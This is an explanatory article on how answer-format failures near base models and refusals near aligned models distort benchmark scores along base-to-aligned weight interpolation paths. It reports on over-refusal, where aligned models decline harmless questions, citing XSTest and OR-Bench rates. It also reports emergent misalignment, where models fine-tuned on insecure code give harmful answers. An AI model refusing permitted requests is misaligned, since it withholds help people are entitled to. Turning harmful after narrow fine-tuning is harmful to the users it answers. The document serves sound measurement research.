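# Instruction following and refusal as confounds when measuring capability between base and aligned model weights

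## Mixing base and aligned weights, and what a benchmark score measures

Weight interpolation makes a new language model out of two existing ones without further training. A language model consists of a fixed computation and a long list of numbers, its weights. When two models share a computation, a researcher can average their weights number by number and run the result as a new model. In alignment research, the two are usually the same model before and after its developer trained it to behave as an assistant. Changing the proportions of the average produces a series of models between the two. Researchers hope that the models in this series differ in how aligned they are but not in knowledge. Benchmark scores are the obvious check, but they can rise or fall along the series for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

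### Base models, aligned models and how they take a test

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It only continues text. Given a bare quiz question, it may write the answer or four more quiz questions, since both are plausible continuations. An aligned model, which many papers call the "instruct" model, is the same model after three further kinds of training. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests with good replies, preference training steers it toward replies that people or a grading model rate higher, and safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests.

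İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Instruct Models for Free* that most of what an aligned model knows comes from pretraining, so it is reasonable to expect the base and aligned versions to know roughly the same things. They also raise the possibility that instruction tuning makes a model forget some of what it learned. Finding out whether it does requires measurement, because reasoning about the training stages can't settle the question.

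An aligned model learned to reply in text with a particular layout, which a chat template reproduces. The template wraps the user's message in special tokens and role labels, and usually ends with a marker that opens the model's reply. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for open models, the conversation is still just a sequence of tokens for the model to continue. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the prompt lacks the marker that opens the reply, an aligned model may continue writing the user's message instead of replying.

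Benchmark software can send the same question to the same model with or without a chat template. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, a documentation page for one of the standard programs, describes one setting for the question's wording and layout and another that adds the model's own special tokens around the question.

The researcher also chooses how many solved examples to put in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt includes none, while a few-shot prompt places a few before the question, which gives a model that only continues text a pattern to follow.

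Then somebody has to mark the answer, which is harder than it sounds. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who develop the harness, describe the root of the trouble: people can word one correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the very models under test. Researchers mostly get around this in one of two ways:

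- Generative scoring lets the model write a response, and a program extracts the answer from the text, for instance by looking for a letter after the words "the answer is".
- Likelihood scoring generates no text. The program computes the probability that the model gives to each candidate answer and counts the question as correct if the right candidate comes out on top.

In likelihood scoring, the program can score the full text of each option, or it can list the options under letters and score only the letters. İrsoy and colleagues use both methods, along with generative scoring for tasks that need it. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) adds a version that measures only the probability of the correct answer, without marking the question right or wrong.

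These choices change scores by large amounts. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models zero-shot on the Challenge part of ARC, a set of school science questions, with two common prompt styles. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% when the prompt showed only the question and the program scored the text of each option, and 72.4% when the prompt listed the options under letters. Falcon-7B's score fell from 40.2% to 25.9% with the same change. Each model's weights were the same in both runs. Because the better style differs between models, no single prompt is neutral for all of them, which complicates comparing a base model with its aligned version.

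### The interpolation path

Write θ_base for the weights of the base model and θ_aligned for those of the aligned model. The mix is

θ(α) = (1−α)·θ_base + α·θ_aligned

where α, the mixing coefficient, is the share of the aligned model. At α = 0 the formula returns the base model and at α = 1 the aligned model; these are the endpoints. Moving α from 0 to 1 produces the interpolation path. A little algebra turns the formula into θ_base + α·(θ_aligned − θ_base), and this form shows what the operation amounts to: take everything that alignment training changed in the weights, and apply a fraction α of it. Many papers write λ for α.

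Spherical interpolation (SLERP) rotates each layer's weight vector through the angle between the two endpoints, while the straight-line mix moves directly between them and produces a slightly shorter vector. *SimMerge* (2026) describes the procedure as scaling both vectors to length one, moving along the arc between them, and rescaling the result to the average length of the originals. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which describes a popular merging tool, presents SLERP as an extension of simple weight averaging. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) use SLERP for their main results in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* and find similar trends with the straight-line mix, so the choice between them matters little for most purposes.

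In practice, a path consists of a handful of models. İrsoy and colleagues vary α in steps of 1/8, and Hu and colleagues in steps of 1/10. Mixing takes no training and can run without a graphics processor, but it requires access to both sets of weights, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Sometimes the two sets don't match exactly. The aligned version of Mixtral 8x22B has special tokens in its vocabulary that the base version lacks, so İrsoy and colleagues kept the aligned model's values for those entries at every α.

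Averaging the weights of two unrelated models generally produces a model that doesn't work. Mixing base and aligned weights seems to work better because the aligned model was trained from the base model. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports no sharp loss barriers between base and post-trained weights, meaning that prediction error doesn't suddenly jump anywhere on the path between them. The mixed models are therefore usable, but error can still change gradually along the path, so their capability isn't necessarily constant.

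### Why researchers want a path

One reason to mix base and aligned weights is practical, since an intermediate model may do some jobs better than either endpoint. İrsoy et al. and Hu et al. both looked for such models. The other reason is scientific and demands much more of the measurements.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. When researchers fine-tune an aligned model only on insecure code, it sometimes starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is the best-known form of induced misalignment, and the papers on it call it emergent misalignment. The effect is much stronger in some models than in others. It would be useful to know why, and in particular whether a model's own alignment protects it.

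Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found something close to the opposite. They took GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, and had a judge model rate the resulting models' alignment on a sentence-completion test that suits both base and aligned models. Models with stronger initial alignment degraded more under the insecure-code training (r = −0.60, p = 0.002), and the correlation was still −0.60 after they controlled for model size. They interpret this as erosion of existing alignment.

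They also give a serious caveat. Initial alignment predicts how far a model's alignment falls after insecure-code training, but not the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Highly aligned models may therefore lose alignment under any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding about the same extra harm to every model. If so, the correlation reflects general sensitivity to fine-tuning and has no special connection with emergent misalignment.

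The p-value is also probably too low. A correlation of −0.60 across 13 models would give p ≈ 0.03. Reaching 0.002 takes roughly two dozen data points, which fits the number of separate training runs, about two per model. Two runs of one model share a starting score, so they are hardly independent evidence about starting scores. A model that starts high also has further to fall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its own benchmark by dividing each change by the largest change possible from the starting score.

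Even if the correlation survives all of that, it comes from comparing models that also differ in pretraining data, architecture, size, developer, and how much they know. Controlling for size removes only one of these differences, and the effect of size is itself unclear. Schreiber and Goldstein find that insecure code affects larger models more (r = 0.67), with the effect concentrated above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues, who ran 13 fine-tuning datasets on eight open models, see no clear relation with size. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, so the two results may be compatible, but it is hard to conclude much from either.

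The models tested by Domingues and colleagues also differed in other ways that could affect their misalignment scores. Ministral-3-14B became the most misaligned, but it also lost 6.67 percentage points of measured capability during fine-tuning, and they warn that part of its misalignment score may reflect that loss. Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment score hardly changed, but it has an unusual architecture in which their fine-tuning method reaches the attention weights of only 16 of 64 layers. It may have resisted because it is robust, or because the training missed much of it. Because of problems like these, their benchmark records capability, coherence and refusal separately from misalignment.

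Comparing a base model with its own aligned version removes most of these differences. The few such pairs in Schreiber and Goldstein give conflicting results. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies on a ten-point alignment scale averages 3.74 for the aligned model and 1.82 for the base model. For Qwen3-30B, the base version shows the larger gap in both runs (0.34 and 1.00, against 0.29 and 0.24), though only one of those four figures is statistically significant. Each pair also provides limited evidence because it has only two endpoints, which differ in alignment and may differ in capability too.

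An interpolation path can give stronger evidence than a comparison between different models, because architecture, size and pretraining stay fixed while alignment changes in steps as small as the researcher likes. The researcher can fine-tune two copies of each model on the path, one on insecure code and one on secure code to address the general-sensitivity caveat, and check whether the gap between the copies grows with α. If it did, and if capability were constant along the path, the result would support alignment as the cause much more strongly than any cross-model comparison could. If capability also changes with α, it could explain the growing gap, which is the same problem the cross-model comparison has. The design therefore depends on capability staying constant, and the usual evidence for that is a benchmark score at each α.

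### Three parts of a score

A benchmark score is the share of questions that the scoring program marks correct. Ordinary generative scoring counts three kinds of response as errors. A refusal is a response that declines to answer, whether or not the model could have answered. An unreadable answer is an attempt from which the program can't extract an answer. The third kind is a readable answer that is wrong.

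Let r be the refusal rate, the share of all questions that the model declines. It attempts the remaining share, 1−r. Let u be the share of those attempts that are unreadable, so that readable attempts make up (1−r)(1−u) of all questions. Let a be the accuracy on readable attempts. All three quantities may change along the path, and at each α the score is

S(α) = (1−r)(1−u)a

This is arithmetic and holds exactly for any model on any benchmark, provided that the program marks refusals and unreadable answers as wrong. The following table uses invented numbers. It keeps *a* at 60% throughout and varies the other two quantities in the expected directions, with a base model that often misses the required format and an aligned model that declines some questions.

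| α | Refusal rate r | Unreadable share of attempts u | Accuracy on readable attempts a | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 60% | 30.0% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% | 60% | 53.5% |
| 1 | 15% | 1% | 60% | 50.5% |

As α increases, the score in the last column rises by more than 23 points and then falls by three, but 60% of the answers the scorer can read are correct at every point. It would therefore be false to conclude from the score alone that alignment training teaches the model a good deal, that the final stretch of training destroys some knowledge, or that the half-and-half mix is the most capable of the three.

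The parts multiply to give the score, so ratios show how much each one changed it. Between α = 0 and α = 0.5, the readable share of attempts rises from 50% to 90%, which multiplies the score by 1.8, and the first few refusals barely lower it. Between α = 0.5 and α = 1, better readability alone would raise the score by a tenth, but refusals cut it by about 14%, so it falls. Some published score curves also peak between the endpoints, but such a peak doesn't by itself prove that the mixed model knows more.

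The error can also run in the other direction, which is more dangerous for the experiment on induced misalignment. Suppose one model leaves 20% of its answers unreadable and gets 65% of the rest right, so it scores 52%. A second model also scores 52%, but all its answers are readable. If these were two points on a path, the curve between them would look flat, and a researcher would report constant capability despite a real 13-point drop in accuracy on readable answers.

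Real paths may be less tidy than the table. For example, the aligned end can produce unreadable answers too. İrsoy and colleagues note that alignment training encourages long, conversational replies, which are harder to parse when a task calls for a short, exact answer. On such a task, u could fall and then rise again.

The accuracy a is not quite the same as capability either, since it covers only the questions left after refusals and unreadable answers drop out. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 of them on chemistry, and a model would get 18 of the chemistry questions and 42 of the others right, or 60% overall. If the model refuses 15 of the chemistry questions, with no change in what it knows, and those 15 are typical of the chemistry set, its accuracy on the remaining 85 drops to about 55%, because the refusals removed questions from its best subject. If it had refused questions from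 its worst subject instead, a would have gone up.

Likelihood scoring avoids r and u because the model writes no reply, so it can't refuse or give a muddled answer. The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the right candidate the highest probability. It still depends on the prompt, as Mistral-7B's 22-point jump on the same science questions shows.

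## Why models near the base end fail questions in chat format

A model scores a point on a generative benchmark in chat format only if it interprets the template's tokens, treats the text as a request for an answer, puts the answer where the scoring program looks for it, and stops. Alignment training teaches all of this, and pretraining may teach some of it, though how much varies a lot between models. A base model can therefore know the answer and still score zero, and a mixed model that is mostly base has part of the same problem.

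### Template tokens the base model has barely seen

A model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. An input table supplies the row that enters the model when a token appears in the prompt. At each step, the model compares its current internal vector with every row of an output table, and the tokens whose rows match best become the most likely to come next. Some models use one table for both purposes.

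Developers often reserve special tokens in the vocabulary before pretraining so that later fine-tuning can use them without changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched a wide range of open models for tokens that had received little or no training. They found some in every model, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, and many models had untrained special tokens. Jamba v0.1 has 1,542 untrained special tokens, and its only trained one marks the start of a text.

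Land and Bartolo also explain how training affects the rows of such tokens. When a model has separate input and output tables, an input row changes only when its token appears in the training text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. The input row of an unused token therefore stays at its small starting value or shrinks toward zero. Output rows change at every step, because the model scores every token as a possible next token. An unused token is never the right prediction, so training pushes the output rows of all unused tokens in a similar direction, and the model learns to give these tokens very low scores. A base model with an untrained template marker therefore gets little information from the marker in a prompt and almost never writes the marker itself.

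Land and Bartolo don't discuss weight mixing, but the interpolation formula also applies to embedding rows. If the base model's input row for a marker is close to zero, the mixed row is roughly α times the aligned model's row, so it points in about the right direction but is shorter. The shorter length may not matter much, since many current models rescale each vector before their layers use it. The layers are a bigger problem because they are mixed too, and at low α they mostly come from a model that never learned what the marker means.

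The output row affects when a model stops, because an aligned model ends its reply by producing an end-of-turn marker. If we hold the internal vector fixed for simplicity, the marker's score in a mixed model is a weighted average of its base-row and aligned-row scores, with weight α on the aligned row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base row gives −10, the aligned row gives 20, and the best competing token scores 12. The marker's score is then −10 + 30α, which is the highest only when α exceeds about 0.73. Below that value, a program that always takes the highest-scoring token never picks the marker, so the model keeps writing. In a real mix the internal vector also changes with α, so the threshold could fall almost anywhere. But unreadable answers could still disappear quite suddenly as the weights change smoothly.

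Researchers can't assume that a base model's special tokens are untrained. Land and Bartolo found that tokens they expected to be unused, such as the one for masking a word, had often appeared in training, probably because code repositories and guides to language models contain them as ordinary text. For Mixtral 8x22B, İrsoy and colleagues used the aligned model's rows for special tokens at every α, but this solves only part of the problem because the layers around those rows are still mixed.

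### Continuing the question instead of answering it

Templates written in ordinary words also cause failures, so special tokens can't explain all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the template affects whether a base model answers at all in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They were studying reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. DeepSeek had applied it directly to a base model, without instruction tuning first, and this only works if the base model sometimes answers correctly.

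They took 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and gave them to six base models with three kinds of prompt:

- The R1 template describes, in plain text, a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and then answers, with tags around each part. The question follows, and the prompt ends where the assistant's reasoning should begin.
- The Qwen-Math template uses the Qwen models' special tokens and asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box, a typesetting command that frames a result.
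- The third prompt has no template and contains only the question.

GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response attempted to answer the question or went off topic, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

The three Qwen2.5 models attempted every question without a template. Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models attempted more questions with the R1 template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which Liu and colleagues describe as a nearly pure base model, attempted the smallest share of questions without a template. So the same template can help one base model and hurt another. When the researchers gave each model its most suitable prompt and sampled eight responses per question, every model solved some problems, so they all had at least some mathematical ability before any reinforcement learning.

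A response that only continues the question is neither a refusal nor an attempt, so the score formula S = (1−r)(1−u)a has no separate term for it. The formula stays exact if these responses are counted in u, along with unreadable answers.

Liu and colleagues next scored two of the Qwen models on five mathematics benchmarks, always taking the most likely token and allowing up to 3,000 tokens per response. They also tried the traditional prompt with four solved examples. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500, where the absolute gap was largest for most prompts, and the unweighted average across all five benchmarks.

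| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 7.9 |
| Four solved examples | 61.6 | 23.8 | 50.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen-Math template | 50.6 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 24.2 |
| No template | 69.0 | 38.2 | 61.8 | 33.1 |

With the same weights, the 7B model's average ranges from 0.0 to 38.2 depending on the prompt format. The zero comes from the R1 template, which is ordinary text, so untrained special tokens can't explain it. Lack of skill is also a poor explanation, because the smaller model does better than the 7B model with that template. The accuracies alone aren't enough to determine how the 7B model failed. It may have continued the question, answered in a form the grader couldn't read, or reasoned badly because the prompt was unfamiliar.

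Some of the smaller differences are less reliable than they appear. The Qwen-Math template beats four solved examples by 2.7 points on the 7B average, but only because it solved four more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The two averages are identical across the other four benchmarks. The published AIME score for the bare question is 0.2, which is impossible with one response to each of 30 problems. It is almost certainly a typo for 20.0, which gives the reported average of 38.2.

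### Writing the answer in the wrong place, and not stopping

A model can answer correctly and still be marked wrong because of where it writes the answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics. Researchers often report that this training also improves scores on unrelated multiple-choice tests. Lyu wanted to know how much of that improvement came from better answers and how much from a change of format.

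Two scoring passes used the same outputs. The first used answer extractors copied from public code, several of which look for a boxed answer. The second used a single extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or stated in the text. For one question about a runner's average speed, the base Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct option in an ordinary sentence, while the trained model gave it in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model's response wrong. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, that extractor measured a 30.6-point gain from training, while the more flexible one measured 9.8 points.

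Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's extractor. Lyu attributes 82% of the 22.5 points to format. That share was 77% when language models read the responses instead of the extractor, so it doesn't depend heavily on the extractor's rules. It was 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed answer, so asking for the format doesn't fix the problem for a model that follows instructions unreliably.

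Lyu applied some of these extractors to benchmarks for which their developers don't use them, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that 82% of the gains in published papers are spurious. The trained models also lack the instruction and safety training of a typical aligned model. But the base models are ordinary, and they usually did answer. In the comparisons behind the 82% figure, Lyu's extractor found an answer in 87% of the base models' outputs and 88% of the trained models'. Across a slightly wider set of models, however, only 26.6% of the base models' readable multiple-choice outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% for the trained models.

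On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, by contrast, both kinds of model used a box in 96% to 97% of readable outputs. Format compliance on a mathematics test therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model will comply on a science quiz. Lyu's data can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the multiple-choice form. Size or training recipe may matter too. In a 32B pair that Lyu also tested, the base model used a box when the prompt asked for one, and almost none of the reported gain came from format.

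Almost all outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest base model in the study, ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens, and Lyu's extractor couldn't read enough of them for a comparison. A model that doesn't stop may hit the limit before it reaches an answer. It may also answer correctly, then invent another question and answer that too. The standard extractor for MATH takes the last box in the output, so it would extract the answer to the invented question. The response would count as readable but wrong, which lowers a and leaves u unchanged. As a result, a would understate the model's capability.

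Trained models can make a similar mistake. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example from DAPO-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning from a Qwen base. It chose the correct option, C, on a question about a planet's rotation, but then added a final line giving the answer as 3. They suspect this habit came from training that accepted only whole-number answers. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also trained by reinforcement learning, gave more unformatted responses than its base model.

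### Why "base" is not one condition

Developers train base models on different kinds of data. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-answer pairs of the kind used for chat models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on each question directly followed by its answer, with no template between them. If so, a bare question matches its training data more closely than a question in a template. This would explain why the model answers so readily without instruction tuning, but outsiders can't inspect the data to confirm it.

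They tried to reproduce the effect by training a version of Llama-3.2-3B, already adapted to mathematical text, on questions joined to their answers. Its average score on the five benchmarks fell from 6.0 to 0.14. But after reinforcement learning with the R1 template, it reached 20.7, while the version without the question-answer data reached 14.8. Given this recovery, the model had probably become used to a format that didn't match the test prompt, rather than lost its mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning could also have taught it some mathematics, though, so the experiment can't rule out a loss of ability.

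Chat templates can also lower the scores of larger Qwen models. Hu, Lu and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-32B base model with bare questions and with two Qwen chat templates. On MATH500, it scored 70.1% without a template, but only 46.8% and 41.7% with the templates. On AIME 2024, the score fell from 16.8% to 4.7% and 5.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it scored 34.9% without a template and 34.9% and 32.3% with them. The templates therefore mainly lowered mathematics scores, whereas Lyu found the format gap on multiple-choice questions and hardly any on free-form mathematics. These studies measured different things, but together they give little reason to assume that either type of benchmark is unaffected by format.

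Other base models can already use a chat template. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on sensitivity to wording, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Qwen families. For the larger ones, Sadrieh used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Llama-3.1-8B followed the chat template only when these additions covered its output layer. Qwen3-8B already used the correct template as a base model, so Sadrieh did not train additions for its output layer. This is a passing remark and not a controlled test, but it fits the account of embedding rows, since the output layer contains the rows a model uses to produce template markers.

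These differences affect any comparison between interpolation paths. A path from Llama-3.1-8B could begin with many unreadable answers in chat format, while one from Qwen3-8B could begin with few. Even if knowledge stayed constant along both paths, Llama's benchmark scores would then rise more steeply. A researcher might conclude that alignment training improves Llama's capability and leaves Qwen's unchanged, when the curves differ only because the two developers used different pretraining data.

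### Understated baselines

This problem has already appeared in reinforcement-learning research. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven popular papers with official scores and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had reported base scores so far below these references that it was unclear what the training had improved. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than a properly evaluated base model. They write that better evaluation would fix, among other things, problems with answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature, output limits and the lack of few-shot examples. Their explanations for individual papers are partly guesswork, and some of the official scores were obtained with few-shot prompts where the papers had used none. Lyu's method of scoring the same outputs twice gives more direct evidence about format.

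One of the seven papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when training rewarded correct answers, 21.4 points when the rewards were random, and 16.4 points when training rewarded format alone. Liu and colleagues gained 18.4 points on their version of the same benchmark without any training, by removing the Qwen-Math template from the prompt. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it makes the random-reward result much less mysterious, because the model evidently already had much of the ability and the prompt was hiding it. Chandak and colleagues note that the misleading rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

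The choice of baseline also changes how much Liu and colleagues' own training appears to help. Their trained 7B model averaged 51.4 on the five benchmarks, which is 24.9 points above the base model with the Qwen-Math template but only 13.2 points above it with a bare question. Their 1.5B model had widely different starting scores with the three prompts, but it reached about 40% after training with each one, provided that the training questions were suitable. They conclude that an unsuitable template suppresses ability that reinforcement learning then restores.

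Sampling is another way to look for hidden ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took the most likely token, but solved after training. In 64 sampled responses per problem, the base model solved each of the 29 at least once. A single sampled response was right 23.5% of the time, too often for lucky guessing on problems with open numerical answers. Training seems to have raised the probability of good solutions that the base model could already produce. However, these problems are a selected group, and the result is not evidence about harder questions that the base model might never solve.

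Random sampling can understate a base model's capability even when the template is right. Hu, Lu and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, from 1 to 0.6. The base Qwen2.5-32B improved from 70.1% to 75.2% on MATH500 and from 34.9% to 41.1% on GPQA Diamond. A version fine-tuned on 920 worked solutions changed by no more than 0.3 points on either test. A high temperature could therefore make capability appear to rise more than it does along a path from base to aligned weights, because it lowers scores more near the base end.

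Still, format and prompting don't account for every gain. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for confidence in its answers, whether or not they are right. The resulting models generally beat models rewarded only for using the required format. This suggests that the training did more than fix the answer format, though a format reward may not remove every other obstacle a base model faces. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the effect of short training to formatting, but finds a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

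Comparing the endpoints of an interpolation path raises the same problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the aligned version of the model in the template study, averaged 45.1 on Liu and colleagues' five benchmarks. It leads the base model by 18.6 points when the base model gets the Qwen-Math template, and by 6.9 points when the base model gets only the question. More than half of the larger gap therefore depends on the base model's prompt. The remaining 6.9 points could reflect real improvement from later training, or elicitation problems that a bare question doesn't remove.

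## Why models near the aligned end refuse benchmark questions

Aligned models seldom have trouble with a chat template, but safety training sometimes makes them decline questions they could have answered. These refusals lower their scores by raising the refusal rate r in the score formula. The rate is close to zero on school mathematics but has exceeded 50% for some models on harmless questions designed to look dangerous.

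### How safety training causes refusals of harmless questions

Safety training teaches a model to decline requests with bad intentions, which often use words about weapons, poisons, viruses and break-ins. A model that learns to refuse partly based on these words will also decline harmless questions that use them. Researchers call this over-refusal or false refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

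Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, reproduced the problem on a small scale. They started from four base models, to minimise interference from earlier instruction tuning, and fine-tuned each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In the standard version, each safety reply opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason. After training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in two test sets. It also fully complied with only 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are worded like harmful ones. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and declined to explain anything that could cause harm.

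The researchers then removed the stock sentence from the replies, leaving only the reasons, and kept the requests the same. Compliance with the safe XSTest prompts rose to 71%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below. This is good evidence that the repeated sentence caused many of the false refusals. Kim and Kim attribute the effect to the model linking a formulaic reply to superficial features of the request. Commercial safety training is far larger and more varied than 256 examples, so the 39% figure is a poor guide to how often released models refuse.

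Cui and colleagues tested 32 released models and found that those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, so developers can apparently improve the trade-off between refusing toxic prompts and answering harmless ones. Two aligned models of similar capability can therefore have different refusal rates, depending on when and how their developers trained them.

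### Flat refusals, partial answers and outside filters

In a flat refusal, the model says it won't help and provides nothing else. In a partial refusal, it answers only some of the question or gives general advice instead. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an open coding model, describes "soft refusals" by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that Meta tested for comparison. In some security exercises, gpt-oss-120b outlined strategies but didn't carry them out. In a hedged non-answer, the model neither openly declines nor commits to an answer. For example, a model asked to rate something on a scale may describe several points of view without giving a number.

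Refusal rates from different papers are only roughly comparable because researchers define refusal differently. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a judge model that rates replies from 0 to 100, with 0 for a refusal or deflection, 50 for a heavily hedged or indirect answer, and 100 for a direct one. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts replies into four classes and merges them into two, counting partial refusals as refusals and partial compliance as compliance. Kim and Kim don't count partial refusals or overly cautious replies as compliance, which makes their rates look worse than a search for flat refusals would.

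The boundary also affects which term of the score formula a reply counts toward. If the program can't extract an answer from a hedged reply, a researcher could count the reply in r as a refusal or in u as an unreadable answer. The score is the same either way, but the choice changes how much of a fall in the score the researcher attributes to refusals.

Companies often run a separate filter that blocks questions or replies it classifies as harmful, so some blocked answers have nothing to do with the model's weights. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested several filters on ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, flagged 13.2% of MMLU, while the aligned model Gemma-2-9B-it refused only 0.2%.

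Changing α doesn't change the filter, so a filter that checks only the questions blocks the same ones at every α. A filter that checks replies may block more or fewer as the replies change. Researchers who run mixed weights on their own computers have no filter unless they add one. But if they take the aligned model's score from a company's hosted service and measure the other points themselves, blocked answers could lower the curve only at α = 1.

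### How often models refuse, by type of benchmark

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct figures for ordinary benchmarks. To check that their safety method didn't cause needless refusals, they also measured Gemma-2-9B-it without the method. They call this the "base model" because it is unmodified, but it is an aligned model. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) adds refusal counts for four aligned models, out of 14,000 responses per model on each of several question sets. The table combines these figures with Meta's for biology and chemistry and with results from tests designed to provoke refusals.

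| Benchmark | Content | Aligned models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, MATH, BBH, HumanEval | Mathematics, reasoning puzzles, programming | Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.0% on each |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.2% |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | Llama-8B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o, Mistral-small | 0.02% to 0.3% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | Gemma-2-9B-it | 1.5% |
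| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Gemma-2-9B-it | 1.5% |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | Llama-8B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o, Mistral-small | 0.3% to 5.1% |
| WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Chem | Hazardous biology and chemistry, multiple choice | gpt-oss-120b | 0.6%, 1.7% |
| Two private Meta tests | Hazardous biology | gpt-oss-120b | 3% to 4% |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | Gemma-2-9B-it | 14.0% |
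| OR-Bench-80K | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | GPT-3.5-turbo-0301, Claude-2.1 | 49%, 73% |

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma with "deep alignment", extra training that teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. This training had almost no effect on Gemma's refusals on ordinary benchmarks, where the deeply aligned version refused between 0.0% and 2.0% of questions. Its refusal rate reached double digits only on XSTest, at 12.8%, slightly below the unmodified model's rate. Zhang and colleagues write that deep alignment often leads to double-digit refusal rates on harmless queries, but this claim may rest mainly on Llama 2, the other model with a deeply aligned version, for which they report more over-refusal.

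MedQA has the highest refusal rates among the ordinary exams. Llama-8B refused in 708 of 14,000 responses, Llama-70B in 633 and GPT-4o in 40. These counts come from a search for phrases such as "as an AI" and "I do not have", and a reply can contain one of those and still answer the question. Cui and colleagues compared phrase matching with GPT-4's judgement on samples from their benchmark and found discrepancies of 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. Errors that large would be larger than most of the refusal rates in the upper half of the table, although they are probably smaller on benchmarks where refusals are rare.

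The same study shows that later training can easily change r. Fine-tuning for a warmer tone cut MedQA refusals from 708 to 56 for Llama-8B and from 633 to 50 for Llama-70B, but raised them from 60 to 91 for Mistral-small. It also raised Llama-70B's TriviaQA refusals from 18 to 80. This is a problem for the proposed experiment on induced misalignment. If the secure-code and insecure-code copies of a model differ in how often they refuse, their benchmark scores may differ even if both kept all their knowledge.

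The high rates at the bottom of the table come from prompts that researchers chose because models might refuse them. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite toxic requests into harmless ones that would still trigger refusals, then used three other models to remove any that remained harmful. They note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals. GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 and Claude-2.1 are also old models. XSTest has become easier for newer models, and Llama-3-70B answers nearly all of its safe prompts properly. Both benchmarks show that over-refusal exists, but they are poor guides to how much refusals would change a capability score.

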